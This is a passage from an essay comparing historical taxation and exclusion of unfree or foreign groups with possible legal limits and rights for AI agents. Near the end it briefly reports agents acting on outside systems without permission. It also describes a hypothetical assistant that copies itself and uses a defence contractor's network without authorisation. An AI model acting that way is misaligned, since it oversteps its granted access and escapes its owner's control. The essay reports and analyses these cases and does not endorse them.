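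|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman slavery | The master | The slave, if the master allowed it | 70 from the peculium, after the master deducted 30 | Manumission, often bought with the peculium and taxed at 5% |
| American slavery | The owner | The owner, though some let slaves keep a little | Usually nothing | Manumission, if the owner agreed and the state allowed it |
| Coverture | The husband | The husband | Up to 150 from the husband for necessaries; otherwise probably nothing | The husband's death or, rarely, divorce |
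| Native American wardship | The United States, in trust for the ward | The ward, often only with an official's permission | Nothing from the account, unless the Secretary of the Interior agreed | A finding of competence, which also made the land taxable |

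## How did governments tax and exclude resident foreigners?

Several governments have charged resident foreigners special taxes and later expelled them or barred others like them from entering. Unlike slaves, these foreigners could usually own and spend what they earned. But most couldn't vote, and they needed the government's permission to enter or stay. Their taxes gave governments a reason to keep them, but that was rarely enough to protect them once voters wanted them gone.

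### England's Jews, from 1066 to 1290

Jews settled in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. By the thirteenth century most English Jews were born in the country, but the law still treated them as a separate people under the king's protection. They could travel and sue in court, and they could lend money at interest, which the Church forbade Christians to do. In return, the king claimed a right to everything they had. A legal treatise of the period held that a Jew could own nothing, because whatever he acquired he acquired for the king. Gaius had written almost the same about Roman slaves. In practice, Jews owned houses and left them to their children, but the king usually took a third of the estate.

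In 1190 a mob in York killed about 150 Jews and burnt the records of what people owed them, so the king couldn't collect the debts either. Royal officials then began to register loans and keep copies in locked chests in the main towns. From the late 1190s a branch of the treasury called the Exchequer of the Jews recorded their taxes and heard their lawsuits. From these records, the king had a fairly good idea of each lender's wealth.

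The main tax was tallage, which the king could impose whenever he liked and at any level. Between 1219 and 1272 Henry III's government imposed 49 levies on the Jews for a total of 200,000 marks, or about £133,000. People who didn't pay could lose their houses and loans or go to prison. In 1253 Elias of London, the community's chief representative, led a deputation asking Henry to let the Jews leave England. Henry was ruining them, but he refused because he would have lost too much revenue. In 1255 officials jailed Elias as a guarantee that the others would pay.

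The levies also made the lenders more enemies. A lender who suddenly needed cash would sell his loans cheaply, often to a courtier who wanted the borrower's land more than the interest. Landowners blamed the lenders, and the knights who represented landowners in Parliament pressed for limits on lending.

Edward I's Statute of the Jewry (1275) banned Jews from lending at interest. It let them trade, practise crafts and lease farmland, but few could make a living that way, partly because they did not belong to the guilds that controlled many trades. It also made them wear a yellow badge and pay threepence a head every Easter. This tax replaced very little of the revenue Edward lost by banning lending at interest, which had paid for most of the levies.

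By 1290 only two or three thousand Jews remained in England, and they had little left to tax. Edward needed money, and Parliament granted him a tax on everyone's movable goods that raised about £116,000, nearly as much as Henry III had demanded from Jews in all 49 levies. Historians generally regard the expulsion as one of the concessions he made in return. On 18 July Edward ordered every Jew to leave by 1 November. They could take their cash and belongings, but he kept their houses and the debts that people owed them.

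### The foreign miners' taxes in California

Chinese immigrants in California could never vote, because federal law let only white immigrants become citizens. State law also barred them from testifying against white people in court. But they owned their earnings, and thousands of them mined gold.

California first taxed foreign miners in 1850, charging them $20 a month for a licence and forbidding them to mine without one. The California Supreme Court upheld the charge that year in *People ex rel. Attorney General v. Naglee*. The judges reasoned that it was a licence fee and not a tax, since a foreigner could avoid it by doing something else. They added that they were deciding "questions of power, and not questions of justice".

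Santa Clara University's *Anti-Chinese Policies* describes the 1850 tax as aimed mostly at Chinese miners, but an 1851 newspaper editorial, reprinted in Hanover College's *Documents on the Foreign Miners Tax*, blamed it for driving out Mexicans and Chileans by the thousand and depriving the town of Stockton of their trade. The editorial also reported that the tax had raised less than it cost to make and enforce the law. The newspaper was campaigning for repeal and may have exaggerated, but the legislature did repeal the tax that year.

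California introduced a new tax in 1852, at $3 a month and soon $4. Far more Chinese miners had arrived by then, and this time most stayed and paid. PBS SoCal's *Before It Embraced Immigrants, California Championed the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882* attributes 90% of the tax's revenue to them. By 1870 they had paid more than $5 million, about a quarter of the state's revenue over the period, according to the National Park Service's *California NHT*.

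Tax revenue from the Chinese seems to have delayed their exclusion. In 1853 legislators introduced bills to bar Asians from the mines, and the leaders of four Chinese associations testified against the bills. Kanazawa (2005), in *Immigration, Exclusion and Taxation*, found that exclusion met opposition in the early 1850s because the state and its counties were short of money and the Chinese were important taxpayers. The legislature passed an exclusion law only after the state's finances improved late in the decade. The American Social History Project's *San Francisco and California Pass Anti-Chinese Laws, 1858-1913* dates that law to 1858 and its defeat in court to 1862.

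The revenue did not protect individual miners from the tax collectors. Charles De Long, a deputy sheriff, kept a diary in 1855 that Hanover College also reprints. One day in July he hunted Chinese miners into the night and sold about 80 licences, worth some $320. An entry from March mentions both that he shot a man and the route he took home. A Chinese miner he robbed or injured couldn't have testified against him.

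Some collectors apparently charged people who weren't miners. In *Ex parte Ah Pong* (1861), the California Supreme Court freed a prisoner because being Chinese and living in a mining district did not make him liable for the miners' tax. The court compared taxing him on that basis to charging everyone in a neighbourhood for a merchant's licence.

### *Lin Sing v. Washburn*

In 1862 California's legislature tried to tax Chinese residents who weren't miners. *California's Anti-Coolie Act of 1862* charged every adult "of the Mongolian race" $2.50 a month, except those who held a mining or business licence or worked only in producing sugar, rice, coffee or tea. The tax therefore fell largely on wage workers in other trades. The act's stated purpose, given in its full title, was to protect "free white labor" and discourage Chinese immigration.

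If a person didn't pay, the collector could seize their belongings and auction them with an hour's notice. Employers were liable for the tax their Chinese workers owed. The collector generally kept 50 cents (20%) of each $2.50 he took in, the state and the county got 80 cents each, and the county's schools got 40 cents. The tax was supposed to make its payers leave, but this division gave many people a financial interest in it.

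Lin Sing paid the tax and sued the San Francisco collector to get it back. Two of the three judges on the California Supreme Court found the tax unconstitutional in *Lin Sing v. Washburn*. Justice Cope reasoned that California could tax Chinese residents as it taxed everyone else, but could not single them out, because the federal government controls foreign commerce, which includes the movement of people. If the state could charge them $2.50, he argued, it could also charge more than anyone could earn and cut off immigration that Congress had allowed.

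The state's lawyers argued that the state's power to tax immigrants began once they had settled. The California Supreme Court had already struck down a $50 tax on arriving Chinese passengers in *People v. Downer* (1857), and Justice Norton saw little difference between that tax and this one. He reasoned that permission to land would be worthless if a state could force people out as soon as they arrived. Chief Justice Field dissented, arguing that the act taxed some residents but expelled nobody, and that its title did not prove what the legislature intended.

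Lin Sing won because California had intruded on a federal power. The ruling gave him no right against the federal government, and on Cope's reasoning Congress could still have excluded the Chinese. Norton also distinguished the licence to mine from a charge for merely living in the state, so the miners' tax survived for another eight years.

Congress ended the miners' tax in 1870, when it forbade states to impose charges on immigrants from one country that they did not impose on immigrants from others. At least one collector seems to have kept collecting it. In *United States v. Jackson* (1874), in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of California, prosecutors charged a Trinity County collector with taking $4 from Ah Koo. The judges thought the 1870 law valid under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, but they threw out the charge because the prosecutors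 had not alleged that Ah Koo was a foreign miner. Another decision from that court, printed in Federal Cases, held that equal protection includes equal exemption from "charges and burdens of every kind".

### Exclusion in 1882 and *Yick Wo*

After the courts blocked California's special taxes, white workers who wanted the Chinese gone turned to Congress. Following the railway strikes of 1877, crowds in San Francisco joined the new Workingmen's Party of California, led by Denis Kearney, an Irish immigrant and cart driver. Batzell (2020), in *Free Labour Capitalism Anti Slavery Origins of Chinese Exclusion*, considers the movement pivotal in pushing both national parties towards exclusion. The movement attacked both Chinese labour and big companies in the language of the campaign against slavery.

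In 1882 Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years, and it later made the ban indefinite. Labourers already in the United States could stay, but the 1882 act forbade courts to make any Chinese person a citizen. Field, by then on the United States Supreme Court, wrote the Court's 1889 opinion upholding Congress's power to exclude foreigners.

The Constitution gave the Chinese residents who stayed more protection from states and cities. In 1880 a federal court struck down a California ban on companies employing Chinese workers. The state argued that it had reserved the power to change company charters. The court replied that California was using this power to drive out the Chinese, and couldn't do indirectly what the Constitution forbade it to do directly.

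The best-known case, *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), concerned laundries. About 89% of laundry workers in the San Francisco area were Chinese, according to Open Casebook's *Continued Exclusion and Segregation*. The city forbade anyone to run a laundry in a wooden building without its supervisors' consent. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and accepted all but one of about 80 others, though the rule itself looked sensible for a city with frequent fires. Yick Wo, who had run his laundry for 22 years and passed his fire inspection, was jailed for refusing to pay a $10 fine.

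The Supreme Court unanimously ordered Yick Wo's release. It held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects any "person" within a state, citizen or not, and that officials can violate it by applying a neutral rule unequally. This gave a foreigner like Yick Wo a constitutional right of his own, which Lin Sing had lacked. The ruling did not help his relatives in China, whom Congress could still refuse to admit.

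### Canada's head tax

While Canada needed Chinese workers to build the Canadian Pacific Railway, Prime Minister John A. Macdonald resisted British Columbia's demands to keep them out. In 1885, with the line almost finished, Parliament imposed a $50 tax on Chinese immigrants, exempting a few groups such as diplomats and merchants. Immigrants from other countries paid no such tax. Chinese immigrants who couldn't pay it weren't allowed to land, and the captain who brought them was personally liable for the money. The Chinese already in Canada could work and own property, but British Columbia had taken away their right to vote.

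Parliament doubled the tax to $100 in 1900 and raised it to $500 in 1903, as much as many labourers earned in two years. The increase to $500 almost stopped immigration at first. About 5,200 people paid the tax in the year to June 1903, but only eight paid it in the year to June 1905. Annual revenue fell from over $500,000 to $4,000.

Immigration then recovered. Chinese workers had become scarce, so their wages rose, and relatives or employers could lend a newcomer the $500 and expect to be repaid. About 7,100 people paid the tax in the year to March 1913, raising more than $3.5 million. The $500 tax raised more money in the long run than the lower rates had, although the results from 1905 alone would have suggested that it was prohibitive.

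Over 38 years, Canada collected about $23 million in head tax from some 81,000 people. The tax was a lot of money for those who paid it, but even in 1913 it supplied only about 2% of federal revenue. British Columbia received a share, which rose to half, and its politicians kept asking for a complete ban.

In 1923, when unemployment was high after the First World War and Chinese immigration was well below its peak, a new Canadian act abolished the tax on Chinese immigrants and barred almost all of them from entering. Fewer than 50 entered in the next 24 years. The act also required Chinese people already in Canada, including those born there, to register with the government.

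### The braceros' missing savings

The United States recruited Mexican farm and railway workers from 1942 under an agreement with Mexico known as the Bracero programme. By 1964 it had issued about 4.6 million contracts. A bracero's contract entitled him to minimum pay, housing and transport, but many employers broke its terms. He was legally a temporary worker who couldn't settle in the country or freely change employers, and his employer could send him home if he complained.

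In the early years employers withheld 10% of each worker's wages as compulsory savings. A man who worked 60 hours a week for six months at the minimum of 30 cents an hour made about $468 and had $47 withheld. The money went through an American bank to the Bank of Mexico and then to other Mexican banks, which were supposed to pay it out when the workers came home. The savings gave workers a reason to return, and officials hoped they would spend the money on farm equipment.

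Many workers never received their savings. Some didn't know that the savings existed, and others went to a bank that had no record of them. They couldn't refuse the deduction, because it came out of their pay before they saw it. The money legally remained theirs, so the deduction wasn't a tax, but it had the same effect on a worker who never got his $47.

Former braceros sued both governments and several banks in the United States in 2001, when many were in their seventies or eighties. The Mexican government set up a fund in 2005 that offered 38,000 pesos, then about $3,500, to each worker who could prove he had taken part. A 2008 settlement offered $3,500 to eligible workers living in the United States. As in the *Cobell* settlement, poor records led to a flat payment that had little to do with what each person had lost. The requirement for documents also excluded people whose papers had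 disappeared over sixty years.

The United States recruited and deported Mexicans at the same time, so the bracero programme didn't move from taxing to excluding as the others did. In 1954 the government carried out mass deportations of Mexicans who lacked permission to work, and some American citizens were caught up in them. It also increased the number of bracero contracts, which reached about 445,000 in 1956. Growers still had labour, but more of it was now under contracts that the government controlled.

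Congress let the bracero programme end in 1964, over the growers' objections. Unions and church groups argued that it exploited Mexicans and held down the pay of American farm workers. Economists later compared states that had used many braceros with states that had used few, and found no sign that ending the programme raised Americans' wages. Growers bought machines or changed crops instead.

### How much did the revenue matter?

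The table compares who benefited from each group with who wanted it gone.

| Group | Who received the money | Importance near the end | Who wanted them gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's Jews | The king | Small, after decades of heavy levies | Landowners in debt |
| Chinese in California | The state and its counties | None from the miners' tax after 1870 | White workers |
| Chinese in Canada | The federal government, with a share for the provinces | A small part of the federal budget | Workers and politicians, especially in British Columbia |
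| Braceros | Mexican banks, which held the savings | None to the American government; growers still profited | American unions and their allies |

England fits the expected pattern best. Henry III kept the Jews while they could pay, and Edward I expelled them when he could raise far more from everyone else. But the Jews' main opponents were people who owed them money, not workers competing with them. California became willing to exclude the Chinese because it needed their taxes less, not because they had stopped paying. Canada's head tax was never large enough to give the federal government much reason to keep Chinese immigration going. Macdonald had delayed restrictions to keep cheap labour, which he valued more than any tax.

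The government that received the money also did not always decide who could stay. California collected the miners' tax, but Congress passed the exclusion act and lost no revenue by it. Mexican banks held the braceros' savings, but Congress ended the programme. A special tax therefore does little to protect the foreigners who pay it if the revenue goes to a different government, or if the government can easily replace that revenue.

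Voters who competed for work help explain the outcome in three of the cases, and in all four the people affected had little or no say in the decision. But all four ended in exclusion, so we can't tell from them how often a special tax leads to it. From 1440 England charged most resident foreigners another tax, usually 16 pence a year for a householder and 6 pence for anyone else. Parliament renewed it several times until the 1480s, then stopped collecting it without expelling the people who had paid.

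## What ended those restrictions, and does the comparison carry over to machines?

Most of these restrictions ended when people with power gained from ending them or lost a war over them. Legislatures elected by men gave married women in Britain and America control of their property. Slavery was still profitable for American slaveholders when the Union army defeated them. The comparison with machines works fairly well for the methods governments use, but it tells us much less about what anyone would owe an artificial being, because people can copy machines and decide in advance what the machines will want.

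### Why men gave wives their property

In 1840 no American state let a married woman both own separate property and keep her wages. By 1880, 30 of the 38 states did, and by 1920, 45 of 48 did. Women could vote for very few of the legislators who passed these laws, so economists have asked how the laws benefited men.

Geddes and Lueck (2001), in *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*, argue that economic growth made coverture expensive for husbands too. A husband couldn't always watch his wife work, which mattered little if she did simple chores beside him. But if she ran a furniture shop, she had little reason to learn the trade or work hard when he would get the money. The couple could end up richer if she kept her earnings. Some couples had already used private contracts to get around coverture, and a study of 638 such contracts in South Carolina found that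 these couples were disproportionately well off.

To test the idea, Geddes and Lueck collected data on 48 states at each census from 1850 to 1920. They estimated how likely a state was to have both a property law and an earnings law, given its wealth per head, the share of girls in school and the share of people living in cities of more than 100,000. All three made the laws more likely. A state with average figures for all three had about a 75% chance of having both laws, while a state one standard deviation below average on all three had a 12 to 20% chance. States where women had campaigned longer for the vote were also more likely to have the laws.

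This is good evidence that richer and more urban states passed these laws first, but weaker evidence that husbands' gains were the reason. Cities also had more newspapers, lawyers and reformers. Girls' schooling could be a result of the laws as well as a cause, although Geddes and Lueck got similar results when they tried to correct for that. In 1860, however, the five states with both laws were poorer than the rest, perhaps because the wealth of Southern states included the value of their slaves.

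Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, doubt that wives' wages mattered much, because so few wives had jobs. Near the end of the century, less than 5% of married women in the United States and about 13% in England were in the labour force. These figures probably miss many wives who took in lodgers or helped in a family shop, but they make it harder to believe that husbands changed the law to gain a second wage. Doepke and Tertilt also cite a study by Evan Roberts, who found that more women worked in states without the laws.

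### Rights for other men's wives

In Doepke and Tertilt's model, a man wants no rights for his own wife, since any power she gains comes at his expense. But he wants his daughters to be able to stand up to their husbands, and he wants his children to marry well-educated people. The model assumes that mothers care more about their children than fathers do, so families spend more on schooling when the mother has a say. He therefore gains when other men's wives have rights.

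A law has to treat all wives alike, so a husband must weigh the benefit to his children and grandchildren against his loss of power over his own wife. Suppose that sharing power with her costs him the equivalent of $100 a year. If schooling hardly raises anyone's earnings, he might value the benefit at $40, and he votes against the law. If industry starts to pay well for educated workers, the benefit might rise to $150, and he votes for it. These figures are invented, but the model has a threshold of this kind. More demand for women's own labour doesn't change his vote in the model, because it shifts schooling from sons to daughters without raising the total.

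The timing fits. In the United States, primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all of them by 1900, while the average number of children per woman fell from almost seven to about three and a half. Supporters of reform in both countries talked increasingly about children. In 1868 a New York merchant told a House of Commons committee that since his state had changed its law, mothers were sending their children to school "almost universally". Doepke and Tertilt found that the share of London *Times* articles mentioning women's rights that also mentioned education rose from 23% in 1840–1869 to 41% in 1870–1899, though they warn against reading much into this.

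They admit that the debates don't match the model in one important way. Politicians mostly thought the laws would help a few women with irresponsible husbands, whereas every family in the model is the same. The statistics can't settle which theory is right, because cities and girls' schools are signs of both better jobs for women and higher returns to education. Still, both theories explain how people without votes could gain rights from people who had them, since the voters had wives and daughters and many of these men stood to gain.

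### Slavery still paid its owners

Economists have found that slavery in the American South was profitable, contrary to Adam Smith's view that slave labour was the most expensive kind. Had Smith been right about the South, owners would have had a good reason to free their slaves. According to Econlib, slaves brought their owners an average return of 8 to 10% a year, about what other American investments paid, and were worth between $2.7 billion and $3.7 billion in total in 1860. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, whose 1974 book is summarised in Weber State University's *Economics of Slavery*, concluded that the system was not in economic decline just before the Civil War.

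Slave buyers feared political change. *Betting on Secession* (Calomiris and Pritchett, 2013) compares slave sales in New Orleans with the political news from 1856 to 1861. Prices fell by roughly a third from their 1860 peak as Lincoln's election led to secession and war. A field hand could pick as much cotton as before, but buyers had become less sure how long they would own him.

Slavery made owners rich but made the country as a whole poorer, if the harm to slaves is counted. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, point out that an owner paid only his own costs, not the slave's. Suppose a slave cost his owner $100 a year, counting food and the yearly cost of the purchase price, and produced $100 worth of extra cotton. If the work and captivity cost the slave the equivalent of $300, slavery destroyed $200 of value, a loss that never appeared in the owner's accounts. Hornbeck and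 Logan estimate that freeing four million people was equivalent to a 4 to 35% increase in American productivity. The range is wide because nobody can say exactly how much slavery harmed a slave.

They think output fell after emancipation because free people refused to work at the pace slaveholders had forced on them. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) instead estimate that emancipation raised GDP by 9.1%, as freed people moved out of farming and to the North. Their model allows for those moves, so the estimate doesn't contradict the evidence that the South itself produced less for many years. In both studies, slaveholders lost their profits.

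A change that benefits a country overall can still fail if the people who would lose from it control the legislature. In theory, those who gained from abolition could have compensated the slaveholders. Britain did this in the 1830s, paying slaveholders £20 million and the slaves nothing. But the American government spent only about $63 million in 1860, and buying every slave at market value would have cost more than forty times that.

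### Revolt, war and public campaigns

In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled. They forced France to abolish slavery there, defeated an army that Napoleon sent against them, and founded Haiti in 1804. Slaves in Jamaica stopped work after Christmas 1831 to demand wages, and the strike became a rebellion. The colony crushed it and executed hundreds of people, but the rebellion helped persuade politicians in London that keeping slavery would mean more revolts. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833.

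The British public had also been campaigning for decades. In 1833 more than a million people, most of whom couldn't vote, signed petitions against slavery. Historians long argued about whether Parliament acted because the sugar colonies were already failing. Eric Williams made that case in 1944, but Seymour Drescher showed in 1977 that the slave trade was still growing when Britain banned it in 1807. The campaign seems to have made more difference than any decline in profits.

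In the United States, abolition took a war, though the North did not enter it to free slaves. Slaves helped change the war's purpose. About half a million escaped to the Union army, which needed workers and soldiers, and some 180,000 Black men served in it. Lincoln justified the Emancipation Proclamation as a way to win the war.

Escape had already weakened slavery near the free states. According to Econlib, as the free Black population grew in Delaware and Maryland, slaves could run away more easily, and owners freed more of them voluntarily. An owner who expected his slave to leave anyway could bargain for a few more years of work in exchange for freedom. By 1860 about 90% of Black people in Delaware were free.

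Doepke, Tertilt and Voena (2012) note that threats of violence and revolution usually don't explain why women gained rights. The two histories suggest that force matters most when the people in power would lose heavily from reform and have no personal ties to those who would gain.

Courts helped when they were willing to hear the case. Elizabeth Freeman, a slave in Massachusetts, sued for her freedom in 1781 and won because the state's new constitution declared that all men were born free and equal. In 1879 Standing Bear, a chief of the Ponca people, asked a federal court in Nebraska to release him after soldiers arrested him for leaving the territory where the government had sent his tribe. The government argued that he had no right to sue, but the judge held that a Native American was a "person" under the habeas corpus law and freed him. Dred Scott lost because the Supreme Court ruled that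 he had no right to sue in federal court.

### The repeal of Chinese exclusion

Congress ended Chinese exclusion in 1943 because it needed China's help in the war against Japan. Japan kept reminding the Chinese in its propaganda that their American ally wouldn't let them in. Madame Chiang Kai-shek, the American-educated wife of China's leader, toured the United States that year, and Congress repealed the exclusion laws within a few months, according to the website Immigration History. President Roosevelt called exclusion a "historic mistake" and told Congress that repeal would help win the war.

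The U.S. State Department's *Repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Act, 1943* gives the new quota as about 105 immigrants a year, a small concession. Opponents worried that thousands more might come from Hong Kong under Britain's large quota, so Congress counted anyone of Chinese ancestry against the 105, wherever they had been born. Repeal itself met little opposition, since a separate 1924 law would have kept most Chinese people out anyway. The new law also let Chinese immigrants become citizens, which mattered more than the quota to those already living in the country. Congress abolished the national quota system in 1965.

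The Chinese in America couldn't have achieved this alone. A foreign government spoke for them, and it had something the US government badly wanted.

### A group that can't vote, strike or testify

The table compares the position of these groups before reform with that of today's AI agents.

| Group | Could they vote? | Could they stop work or leave? | Could they testify? | Who else gained from reform? |
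|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wives | No | Sometimes, but leaving was costly | Usually, though rarely against a husband | Fathers with daughters |
| Slaves in the American South | No | By escaping, at great risk | Not against white people | The Union army |
| Chinese residents before 1943 | Only if born in the United States | Yes | Yes, by the 1870s | The government, in wartime |
| Today's AI agents | No | They can refuse a task, but the operator can retrain or replace them | No | Owners, in some kinds of trade |

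An artificial being with interests of its own would start from a worse position than any of the others. It would have to rely mainly on humans who gained from its rights or cared about it. The incentive that Geddes and Lueck describe may be weak because a developer, unlike a husband, can retrain a machine to get better work from it. If training proved unreliable, the developer might gain by letting the machine keep something it wanted.

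The reasoning about other men's wives carries over more closely to machines. An owner might want his own agent to have no rights but prefer to trade with agents that have their own money, so that he can collect if a deal goes wrong. However, a fund like the peculium would let him collect without letting the agent keep anything.

Few legislators have the kind of personal stake in machines that fathers had in their daughters. That could change if engineers ever made the uploads that Hanson describes, because a politician's mother might become an upload, or the politician might expect to become one. People's attachment to companion chatbots may be an early and much weaker form of that stake. If nobody loves a machine and its owner profits from its having no rights, the history gives little reason to expect voluntary reform.

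### Where the comparison holds

Legislatures have used definitions against people much as Utah has against AI. In 1656 Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an English father and an African mother, won her freedom in a Virginia court, partly because of her father's status and her baptism. Virginia's lawmakers then removed both grounds, so later claimants with the same facts had no case. A 1662 law gave a child the status of its mother, and a 1667 law provided that baptism didn't free a slave.

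The American laws against AI personhood also decide the claimant's status before a judge can look at the facts. In both cases, the people who write the rules gain from them. Virginia's planters owned the children whom the 1662 law made slaves, and Ohio's bill would give whatever an AI produces to the people or companies behind it. But Key existed and had asked a court for her freedom, and nobody has shown that any machine is in her position.

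Governments can also refuse to register someone. Alexander and Simon explain that states recognise human beings through documents such as birth certificates, and that a person without them may be unable to use rights she has in principle. They warn that a gap between the legal status people have and the status they believe they deserve has often led to conflict. The same could happen with artificial beings if they or enough humans came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law was wrong about them.

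### The case against comparing machines to slaves

Chesterman calls the analogy with emancipation "powerful but perilous". He thinks comparing AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising what human rights movements achieved, because it ignores the difference between feeling something and simulating it. He also cites Neil Richards and William Smart's "android fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a machine that behaves socially must be a moral agent.

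He is right about today's chatbots. Frederick Douglass didn't need a theory of consciousness to show that he minded being robbed of his wages. But machines don't have to resemble Douglass for us to compare the legal methods. A government can apply the same rule to a person and to a thing, although it matters a great deal which one it is.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), the best-known argument for keeping robots as property. She argues that people should answer for what robots do because people design them, own them and choose their goals. In her view, treating a robot as a person wastes time and money that humans need, lets companies escape blame, and devalues the idea of a person. She later regretted the word "slave" because of its history.

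She advises against building robots to which people would owe anything. This is sensible but incomplete because, like Metzinger's proposed ban, it would need a rule for such machines that somebody builds anyway. A machine's legal status as property would not settle what people owe it, just as Key's did not settle what people owed her.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object even to Bryson's metaphor. In "Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" (2020), they argue that a robot can't be a slave because nobody can dehumanise something that was never human. In their view, rights belong to living beings with bodies and relationships, and a robot is a tool that some people use on others. They want researchers to focus on biased software, low pay for the workers who label data for AI systems, and the loss of privacy.

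The state laws partly support their worry about distraction, though the distraction unexpectedly came from people who oppose rights for robots. Legislators in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have voted on whether AI is a person, and none of the three resulting laws addresses bias, pay or privacy. The claim that no machine could ever hold rights is much harder to defend. It depends on the view that only living things can matter for their own sake, and philosophers who think a good enough copy of a brain would have feelings reject that view.

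### Copies, votes and benefits

Even if some machines had moral status, a government couldn't give them every right that it gives humans and expect the same results. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that many political rules assume populations grow slowly, and that minds that can copy themselves would break that assumption.

Suppose 10,000 people vote in a town election, and an AI with a vote makes 10,001 copies of itself that morning. If each copy can vote and costs $1 an hour to run, the AI can outvote the town for about $10,000. Adding that many voters by having children would mean raising 10,001 of them and waiting eighteen years. An AI that doubled its number of copies every day would have more than a billion after a month.

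A legislature could divide the original's vote among its copies, so that ten copies had a tenth of a vote each. This would remove the political incentive to copy. But a copy that had lived its own life for twenty years would still have only a tenth of a vote, and human parents don't lose part of their vote to their children. A waiting period before new copies could vote would be fairer to them, but an AI willing to wait could still gain votes by copying itself. The only reliable fix may be to limit copying. The equivalent for humans would be an extreme restriction on having children, but a limit seems easier to justify for beings that can multiply a thousandfold within hours.

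Benefits paid per person raise the same problem. If a government guaranteed every person $1,000 a month, each new copy would have a claim to it, and a few determined copiers could bankrupt the programme. Shulman and Bostrom add that some digital minds might get far more happiness than a human from each dollar. A government that tried to maximise total happiness might then have to give them nearly everything.

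The US Constitution originally counted three-fifths of the slaves in each state when it divided up seats in the House of Representatives. The slaves couldn't vote, so the extra seats went to the white voters who held them in slavery. If copies counted towards a district's population but their owner controlled them, the owner's district would gain power in the same way.

### Wanting what the maker chose

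Giving the copies their own votes might not help, because their maker could decide how they would want to vote. Opponents of votes for women argued that a wife would vote as her husband told her, giving him two votes. This was insulting and mostly wrong, since husbands had only limited influence over their wives' beliefs. A developer can have much more influence over a machine's preferences.

John Stuart Mill saw the beginnings of this problem in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He argued that men wanted their wives to be willing servants, and so brought girls up to think that obedience was their nature. But this upbringing never fully worked, and many women demanded their rights anyway. Slaveholders also tried to make slaves content, but slaves kept running away. People could therefore see that women were not naturally obedient and that slaves were not content.

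That evidence may be missing for machines. A developer could train a conscious system to enjoy its work, never ask for pay and deny having feelings, or train a system without feelings to beg for its freedom. Testimony from either system would be very weak evidence unless researchers could check it against what was happening inside the system.

Philosophers disagree about whether making a being want to serve wrongs it. Steve Petersen argued in 2007 that it needn't, because a robot that loved doing laundry would be living the life it wanted, and nobody would have taken a different life away from it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) object with the example of a conscious probe whose designers make it long to fly into the sun. The probe dies happy, but its designers seem to have given it too low an opinion of its own worth. Schwitzgebel and Garza think anyone who builds a being with human-level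 moral status should give it self-respect and the freedom to question its values.

Petersen's argument is persuasive for a robot designed to want to do laundry, but much less so for a probe designed to want a mission that will kill it. If the probe's life matters as much as a human's, its enthusiasm doesn't show that the mission is acceptable, because the people who wanted the mission made the probe enthusiastic about it. A law could require makers to leave such a being able to change its mind, but regulators would need a way to tell whether it could.

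### Does a created being owe its maker?

The last difference is that a machine exists because somebody built it on purpose. An owner might say it would never have existed if he hadn't expected to profit from it, so it has no right to complain about the terms.

Schwitzgebel and Garza answered this in an earlier paper, "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015). They imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After a couple of years, its owner decides he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot objects to being killed for a magazine, and the owner calls it ungrateful. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that parents can't kill a child on the grounds that they gave it life. They argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because the makers chose to create them and decided what they would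 be like.

The argument dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Robert Filmer claimed that fathers had absolute power over their children because they had begotten them. John Locke answered that parents don't really make a child, since they have no idea how to design an eye or a heart. He conceded that someone who could do that might have some excuse for destroying his own work. AI developers train modern systems without fully understanding how they work, which puts them closer to the parents Locke described and weakens any claim they might make to that excuse.

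Schwitzgebel's reply seems right about killing and permanent ownership, but it leaves room for the smaller claim that a maker should be able to recover what the being cost. Many poor migrants to colonial America paid for their passage with four to seven years of work and were then free. They had usually agreed to this beforehand, but a machine can't agree to anything before it exists. Hanson's uploads are a partial exception, since the original person could accept the debt on behalf of a copy that would share her memories and values.

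A law that allowed such repayment would need to cap the debt and set an end date. Otherwise the owner could keep adding charges for electricity and storage, and the being would never finish paying. Giving the being its own company wouldn't solve this, because somebody else could still own or dissolve the company. Alexander and Simon quote Schwitzgebel as saying that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder".

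## Could a government enforce such limits?

A government could enforce most of these limits on companies that sell AI openly, but few of them on someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Officials need to know whose agent did something, and then reach its owner or the machines it runs on. For some taxes, they also need to measure what the agent did. Even an owner who wants to obey the rules may not be able to make an agent follow them. In 2026, AI developers reported that their agents had acted on outside systems without permission.

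### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI knocks on her door because her home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The agents that tested the routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the new route.

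To hold a person responsible, investigators have to tie the act to whoever sent that agent, which might be the householder, a mapping service or a stranger. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity and compare it to a bank's duty to check who its customers are. "Thick" identity means telling one AI from another, by sorting all the copies and helpers into units that each pursue a steady set of goals. The law would need thick identity to penalise the AI itself.

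Some people think a government will have to enforce such limits, because an owner can't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop. The argument applies to any AI that changes its behaviour when breaking a rule would make its goal harder to reach, whether or not it has feelings.

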